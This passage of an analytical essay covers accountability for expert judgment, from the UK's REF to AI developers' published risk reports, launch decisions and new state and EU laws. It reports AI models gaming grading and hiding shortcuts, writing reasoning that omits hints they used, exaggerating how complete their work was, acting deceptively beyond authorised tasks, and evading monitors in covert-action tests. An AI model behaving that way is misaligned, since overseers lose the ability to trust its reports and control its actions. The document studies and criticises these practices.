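The UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF) shows how expert judgment expressed in words can become a number. Every few years, panels of academics assess the research of British universities. They grade each piece of work for originality, significance and rigour, from one star (recognised nationally) to four stars (world-leading), or leave it unclassified.

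In 2015 *The Metric Tide*, an independent review led by James Wilsdon, considered whether citation counts and similar indicators could replace the REF panels. It compared 15 indicators with the panels' grades for almost 150,000 pieces of work, found that the results differed significantly, and advised against relying on the indicators alone. In 2019 Traag and Waltman replied that a fair comparison should look at whole institutions instead of single papers, because the REF exists to assess institutions. They found that indicators and panels agreed fairly well at that level in physics, clinical medicine and public health.

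Neither side's case prevents people from turning the panels' own verdicts into a metric. Newspapers rank departments by their average number of stars, and the funding formula in England has given four-star work four times the weight of three-star work, with nothing for anything lower. Consider two invented departments of the same size in the same subject:

| | Department A | Department B |
|---|---|---|
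| Four-star work | 0% | 50% |
| Three-star work | 100% | 0% |
| Two-star work | 0% | 50% |
| Average stars | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Funding points | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

A and B tie in the league table, but B gets twice as much money. When the funders chose the weights, they decided that one world-leading paper was worth four excellent ones. The panels never made that judgment, but someone who sees only the final sum would not know this.

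Universities then used the star ratings to judge individual academics. Before the 2014 exercise, many had colleagues grade one another's papers to choose whose work to submit, so a low internal grade could exclude an academic. For 2021, the funding bodies required universities to submit all staff with significant responsibility for research. The share of work graded four-star rose from 30% in 2014 to 41% in 2021, but because the rules had changed, the increase doesn't show how much the research had improved.

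People can adopt a score as their own goal even when nobody pays them to, which Nguyen calls value capture. Someone begins with rich or still-forming values, meets a simple public version of them, usually a number, and adopts that version in their place. *The Score* (2026) contrasts this with games, where players take up a scoring system for fun and can drop it afterwards. Nguyen's earlier paper cites research on the rankings of American law schools. At first, administrators weighed the rankings against other things they valued, but within a decade most seemed to have made a higher rank their main goal.

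A rating scale can change how testers judge a model even when nobody is gaming it, so the problem goes further than Goodhart's law. A tester who used to ask whether she would let her father use a model may begin to ask whether it rates a two or a three. Removing bonuses wouldn't prevent this. Writing down her impressions before she sees the scale may help, although an experienced tester will already know the scale.

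In launch records, a hidden score shows up as words with points attached, ratings bunched just above a cutoff, or a chart of average ratings in a board presentation. The researchers who added up the HCR-20's factors did something similar, though only to study the tool. A developer should show all the ratings with their reasons and never an average, though it can't stop outsiders from calculating one. A company deciding whether to launch doesn't need a formula, unlike the REF's funders, who have to divide money between universities.

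### Doubts that nobody writes down

An honest record can be used in court against the company that keeps it. In a US lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents, such as a tester's note that a model might talk someone out of taking their medication. When state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI, they asked for documents on sycophancy. A company lawyer might therefore reasonably advise staff to write less.

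Google did something like this. In the US government's antitrust case against it, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that Google had taught staff to avoid certain words associated with monopoly. Many internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless somebody changed the setting, and employees copied lawyers into ordinary business emails to make them look legally privileged. Mehta criticised these practices but did not penalise the company for them.

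Signs of the same habit in a launch file would include lawyers copied on routine test reports and messages suggesting a phone call whenever somebody raises a worry. A reviewer can also ask testers privately whether they have doubts that the record omits.

Aviation gives people a reason to report. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, controllers and others. If someone breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration normally waives the penalty. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, though nobody knows how many people would have reported without the waiver.

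An AI developer can promise not to punish its testers, but only lawmakers and courts can keep the testers' notes out of a lawsuit. Such protection could deprive an injured user of evidence. As a compromise, a 2005 US law on patient safety protects certain analyses that hospitals prepare for outside safety organisations, but patients can still get their medical records. A similar law for AI could protect testers' speculation while keeping the conversations, the decision and its reasons available to courts.

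### Records that an AI model wrote

Writing a convincing case for a bad decision used to take some effort, and the writer might notice the weak points along the way. A language model removes most of that effort. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, with sides assigned at random. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, it was the more persuasive debater in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. Without those details, it did about as well as people. GPT-4 couldn't choose the easier side to argue, and it is much weaker than today's models.

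Experts already delegate some of their written judgments to AI. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified about 21% of the reviews for the next ICLR conference as entirely AI-generated. Its software can make mistakes, and some reviewers may have reached their own verdict and used a model only to write it up, but someone whose paper was rejected can't tell which reviewers did that.

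Even a model's explanation of its own recommendation may be unreliable. In 2025 Anthropic researchers gave models questions that contained hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet relied on a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. The explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average, so a reader who took length as a sign of care would have tended to trust the less reliable ones.

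American police forces have had this problem with their reports. Some officers use Draft One, an Axon product that drafts reports from body camera audio. In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that the product did not save its first draft, so nobody could later check which words the officer had changed. In October California passed a law requiring police to disclose the use of AI in a report and to keep the first draft.

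A developer could follow the same rule and keep every prompt and draft. Hart could also ask a model to argue for the opposite decision using the same file. If both versions read equally well, he should ignore the prose and look at the evidence. Then he can ask Quint to explain her decisive reason aloud, without the document, and answer questions about it. She could rehearse, but she would at least have to understand the argument. None of these studies tested launch records, so it isn't clear how often AI drafting would hide a bad decision.

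### Intelligent accountability

O'Neill's 2002 BBC Reith Lectures proposed an alternative she called intelligent accountability. Institutions would have some freedom to govern themselves in ways that suit their work. They would still report on that work, but not in endless standard detail or through a few stock indicators. Independent people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence would review each institution's account and publish their own judgment.

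This would help with several of the failures. An experienced reader is more likely to notice stock phrases and can understand reasons from a tester that a member of the public couldn't follow. METR's reviews of Anthropic come fairly close to what O'Neill described.

Her lectures don't specify who chooses the assessors, what they may see, or what happens if the institution rejects their verdict. They also give no rule for how much freedom to give an institution that outsiders have good reason to distrust, such as an AI developer, which profits from launching.

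The REF shows why these details matter. Its panels consist of independent experts, as O'Neill wanted, but in 2014 about 900 academics had to assess 191,150 pieces of work. If two of them read each piece, each academic had to read an average of more than 400 in about a year, alongside other duties. The funders then converted their judgments into points. A developer that wants to follow O'Neill should therefore decide in advance how many hours its reviewers will have and what the company must do if they object. It should also rule out converting their verdict into a score.

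## What AI developers' published records let outsiders check

Quint's launch record is fictional, and no AI developer appears to publish anything like it. Real developers publish policies that explain how they make decisions and a system card for each major model. Anthropic also publishes risk reports that cover its models together. This table shows what an outsider could check using public documents in December 2026.

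| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Good. Its policy names who approves what, and old versions stay online. | Partial. It names the bodies that advise and decide, but not what their members argued. | Partial. Its framework says when a launch needs a safety review. |
| Reasoning | Good on biological weapons. Poor on automated research, where it keeps key evidence secret. | Partial. It reports good and bad test results. Its new safety cases would help if it published them. | Partial. It reports test results and explains some of its choices. |
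| Consistency | Partial. It asks the same questions about each model, but has reworded the thresholds. | Poor. It shelved one model and released the next, and outsiders have little to compare. | Poor. Outsiders have few explained decisions to compare. |
| Outcome | Partial. It has corrected one of its own risk ratings. | Partial. It has described a serious incident and its response. | Partial. It has described a training mistake and its effects. |

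Anthropic publishes the most, so its critics have the most to work with. A developer doesn't become more accountable by giving them less.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. The report covers every model the public can use, and any internal model that poses much greater risks of certain kinds. For each threat, Anthropic must describe its evidence about the models' capabilities and behavior, its protections, and the remaining risk. It must also give an overall level of risk and explain whether the benefits justify it, much as FDA reviewers do for a drug.

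Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then read both and make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards, but they must approve the report themselves if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other companies already create. The extra approval makes sense because any developer can say its rivals would go ahead anyway. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to publish the internal criticism, so outsiders may never learn whether a colleague objected.

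In each report, Anthropic must also describe protections that changed or lapsed, and review its decisions to start using new models internally between reports. It must explain how it made those decisions and whether they still look reasonable. This is a narrow check on outcomes, because Anthropic doesn't have to revisit a public launch or a conclusion that a model fell below a threshold.

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed more than the rule required. It had found that filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. Its February report had not considered those platforms. According to The Next Web, Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it originally published. It also disclosed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models, including Mythos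 Preview, outside their assigned work, and that this remained possible for several weeks. Anthropic learned of that problem from an outside tip.

Anthropic's policy page, last updated in May (Anthropic, 2026), also admits several smaller failures to follow the company's own rules in the policy's first year. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and responded by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six, arguing that the short interval had led to rushed tests. That is plausible, but outsiders should look closely whenever a company responds to missing a standard by loosening it.

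### Automated research, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

Two of Anthropic's thresholds depend heavily on judgment, one for models that could automate AI research and one for models that could help develop new chemical or biological weapons. The table shows the company's verdicts on six models.

| Model (2026) | Automated AI research | Novel chemical or biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February) | Not crossed, but the assessment was "more subjective than we would like" | Not crossed, under an older threshold |
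| Mythos Preview (April) | Not crossed, with less confidence than for any earlier model | Risk low even with a public release, with substantial uncertainty |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Not crossed; well below the company's engineers | Not crossed, but much less clear than before |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | Not crossed; confidence lower than in earlier risk reports | Not crossed, with some uncertainty |
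| Opus 5.5 (22 September) | Not crossed; "far from" replacing researchers | Not crossed; several of the same weaknesses |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | Not crossed | Not crossed |

For Opus 4.6, the research threshold was the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. A model now meets the threshold if it can replace all the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if the speed of AI progress has doubled and automation plausibly helped cause the doubling. The same test defines a "highly capable" model in the rules for outside review.

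Doubling the speed of progress is a demanding condition because yearly gains multiply. In the policy's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At double speed, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Making researchers twice as productive wouldn't necessarily double the speed of progress.

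Anthropic has changed the evidence it relies on as its models have improved. Its verdict on Opus 4.6 relied mainly on the staff survey, and it was uneasy enough about that judgment to publish a separate report on the risk of sabotage. With Mythos Preview, capabilities improved faster than the earlier trend, but the company attributed the gain to causes other than AI's help with research. By September it had stopped running the old automated tests because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them.

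For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave the most weight to its own daily use of the model. Staff had relied on it extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. It often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was and ignored important instructions. Anthropic had published examples of such mistakes in April and June, but this time it described them only in general terms, without explaining why. That made it harder for outsiders to check the evidence Anthropic weighted most heavily.

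A new test, CoBench, partly makes up for this. The model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date, and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. It set that figure in August, before publishing the results for Mythos 5.1. A lower score is evidence that a model can't replace them, but a higher score wouldn't prove that it can.

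Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on CoBench than Opus 5. Staff had found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work, so Anthropic suggested that the test might be at fault, perhaps because Mythos 5.1 tended to cut its investigations short. A company could easily abuse this kind of reasoning, but here it counted against the company's own conclusion because it made the new model look more capable.

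Anthropic's evidence about the speed of progress is much harder to assess. The company tracks its models on an index that combines many benchmarks, which shows a one-off jump with Mythos Preview and then a return to the old pace of progress. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with a 95% interval of 158.20 to 169.00 that easily includes the scores of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic also has internal measures of how much AI speeds up its research, but it removed many of them from the public version of the August report.

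The material missing from the public version changed the message. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a factor of 2.

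Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons to hide the figures, but it could still have stated its uncertainty. Writing "probably a little below two, though possibly above" would not have helped a competitor.

The verdict on Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, four days after METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR (2026) had also tested Mythos 5.2 and thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it was uncertain. It wrote those observations in September, before it finished the larger study. Anthropic could edit METR's summary for the system card, and METR approved the final text.

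In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to the verdict on these grounds. He puts METR's estimate at about 1.9, possibly as high as 3. He also calls Anthropic's risk verdicts in general "a function of vibes", though he thinks they are mostly good ones.

Anthropic could argue that a factor of 1.9 is still below 2, and that METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, whereas the threshold covers AI capabilities as a whole. But the range reaches 3, so the verdict was close, and outsiders can't settle it because parts of METR's report are redacted. The August risk report is the latest, and the next is due by February 2027 under the policy.

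### Novel weapons

The record on weapons is much easier to challenge because Anthropic publishes evidence on both sides. A model crosses the threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Experts rated how much Mythos 5.1 helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any of the company's models a 4.

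In another, less reassuring exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

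The threshold concerns that kind of substitution, so Anthropic had to explain why the model still fell short. It said the model rarely produced new ideas, went along with users' poor plans, sometimes misreported what published research had found, and gave estimates without warning that they were guesses. The crop exercise also compared generalists with ordinary specialists, not with the world's best. This explanation is reasonable, and a biologist who disagrees can see which step to dispute.

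An outsider might start by checking which version of the model the experts used. They mostly used a variant without the usual safety training, and Anthropic suspected that its weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the finished model. If so, their results would make the finished model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic disclosed this problem and said that it modestly reduced the company's confidence.

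Anthropic also plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past gene synthesis companies' screening, because it doubts that a good score shows the designs would work biologically. That is a good reason, and the company published the final results anyway.

Outsiders have a harder time tracking how confident Anthropic is. In June, it called its verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than before. In September, it held the same verdict on the slightly stronger Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", which sounds more confident. Greater confidence might be justified, because biologists who had tried both models rated the new one no higher. But Anthropic has no fixed scale for confidence, so readers can't tell whether its confidence rose or only its wording changed.

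By November, the system card for Mythos 5.2, as Mowshowitz quotes it, reported that graders thought it would take 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably fell below the threshold, but asks what number would have put it above. Anthropic could state that number before its next exercise and still treat it as one piece of evidence.

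A wrong verdict here would do less damage than it might seem, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than weaker models even though it judged that neither had crossed the threshold. For a model that does cross it, Anthropic plans largely the same safeguards, and would also identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that developers now make many decisions before a model clearly crosses a threshold, and proposes formal warning levels in between. With those levels, outsiders would at least know in advance what triggers the extra protection.

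### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk reports also consider misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The company rated the risk of a resulting catastrophe as very low until August 2026, when it raised the rating to low because models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later said it still thought its arguments probably supported a lower rating, but that these incidents had made it less certain.

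This is sensible, since an unexpected incident is evidence that the people assessing a model may have missed other things. But the rating no longer follows from the published arguments, and readers can't tell what would lower it again or raise it further.

The timing is also confusing, because the company had already written in the summary of its June system card that its assessment "remains that risk is low". The wording may just be loose, but if "low" and "very low" are separate ratings, the company should not use them interchangeably.

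The argument behind the rating is easier to check. The August report divides it into eight claims, one of which is that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. For each new model, Anthropic says which claims have become weaker, so an outsider can check one claim without reviewing the whole argument.

Mythos 5.1, for example, was the first model to beat Mythos Preview on tests of covert action. Anthropic replied that it had also started using a stronger model as the monitor, and concluded that the claim was not significantly weaker. Its figures only partly support that conclusion. Mythos Preview escaped the old monitor in 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 escaped the new one in 13.9% with written reasoning switched on, but in 22% with it switched off, so without written reasoning the model had improved faster than the monitor.

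### Rewording the thresholds

Anthropic reworded one of the two thresholds three times in 2026, each time shortly before it had to apply the new wording:

- On 2 April it made clear that the research threshold referred to the speed of AI progress and not to researchers' productivity. The system card for Mythos Preview followed five days later.
- On 26 May it revised the weapons threshold. It judged Mythos 5 in June.
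- On 8 July it revised the research threshold again. The August report covered its models as of 15 July.

Anthropic kept the old wording of its policy online, dated each change and gave a reason. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes for the board's approval, and they also decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. Outsiders most need to know how the pending model would have fared under the old wording, but the published log doesn't include this.

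The reasons vary in quality. Anthropic describes the April changes on its policy page as clarifications that did not significantly alter the policy, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" in the policy's own log. The log's only explanation for the May change is that the new wording would better track the threat. In the policy that applied to Opus 4.6, the weapons threshold was substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme. The present wording makes the threshold easier to cross by covering smaller teams, but harder to cross by requiring the model to stand in for a rare specialist. An outsider can't easily tell which effect is larger.

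Anthropic explained the July change best. People had asked whether a model would cross the threshold if AI progress stayed steady but would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic decided it would not, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating. That reason is coherent, but two months later Anthropic wrote that its use of AI had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", which is close to the case it had excluded.

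These revisions followed a much larger one, version 3.0, in February 2026. Until then, the policy committed Anthropic to reduce its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow the recommendations if others don't. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

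GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, gives the change qualified support in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company were honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow, but thinks the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he no longer takes such documents literally. He expects a developer to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act on an obvious danger that the threshold had missed. He still wants companies to honour a threshold when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

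Anthropic and Mowshowitz are both partly right. Anthropic dropped some of its early numerical rules, such as a sixfold safety margin between tests, because nobody could measure them reliably, and an honest argument is better than a false measurement. But outsiders are less likely to notice when a company revises an argument than when it changes a number. Mowshowitz's rule would sometimes make Anthropic take precautions against a harmless model, but outsiders could trust the threshold.

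### OpenAI and the model it shelved

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews what a model can do and how well its safeguards work, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. Outsiders can also consult the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 and *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November. They can learn from these documents who should have been involved in a launch, but not whether any of those people disagreed.

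In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

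After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over behavioural problems such as deception, and the GPT-6.1 decision is good evidence that it meant this. It also promised to listen to its testers when the metrics looked good, but the GPT-6.1 decision doesn't show whether it would, because the metrics looked bad. OpenAI does not appear to have published a tester's qualitative objection together with its response for any release since GPT-4o. Testers may not have objected, or their objections may have stayed inside the company.

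OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In the system card, OpenAI reported that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated office work, but that in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. OpenAI also reported more signs that the model knew when it was being tested. It deserves credit for publishing the bad results with the good. But to check whether its judgments were consistent, an outsider would need to know why OpenAI accepted these faults in 6.2 and not those in 6.1, which a comparison with GPT-6 can't show.

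*Managing frontier AI risk* may eventually help outsiders check OpenAI's safety judgments. It reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

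Safety cases come from engineering. Britain required them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and argue that its precautions are good enough, and a regulator decides whether to accept the argument. A safety case suits qualitative judgment because the operator can include evidence that can't be reduced to a number, and a reader can challenge any step of the argument.

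A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod fleet had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, so they treated the work as paperwork and missed the danger. An AI developer that has already announced a release date could easily make the same mistake. Outsiders could check for it if OpenAI published its safety cases or let a reviewer read them before launch.

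### Google's account of a training mistake

In September 2025, Google DeepMind included safety case reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework for launches of models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, which Google published in October 2026, explains one of the company's policies unusually clearly.

Google does not penalise a model for what it writes in its reasoning, and it explains why with an example from one training run, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning too. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. It had partly learned not to mention them, so the 61% drop alone would have been a misleading sign of progress.

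An outsider can follow this argument from the evidence to the policy, but the argument supports a training method, not a launch decision. Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, and that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A reader can't learn from those results how close the launch decision was, or whether anyone at Google argued against launching.

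### What the law makes developers write down

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks, follow it, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. When they release a new model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, by the law firm CMS, describes these duties as fairly light compared with those of drug companies.

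Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic would therefore have to explain many changes to its thresholds even if it no longer wanted to. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires a company that redacts part of a published document to keep the full text for five years. But it doesn't require a developer to explain why it launched a particular model despite the evidence against doing so.

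New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles California's law. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. If the auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass easily.

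The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a record like Quint's. Developers that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. They must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would no longer hold, and explain how they decided to go ahead. These requirements correspond to Quint's decisive reason, her note on what would change the decision, and her account of who judged.

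But the report goes to the regulator, and the public can expect at most a summary. The AI Office can ask questions, so it is a proper forum by Bovens's definition. Whether the code makes these judgments accountable in practice depends on whether the office has enough people who can recognise a weak argument and whether it ever rejects one.

The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. Six of them, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported this month. The deadline implements a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.
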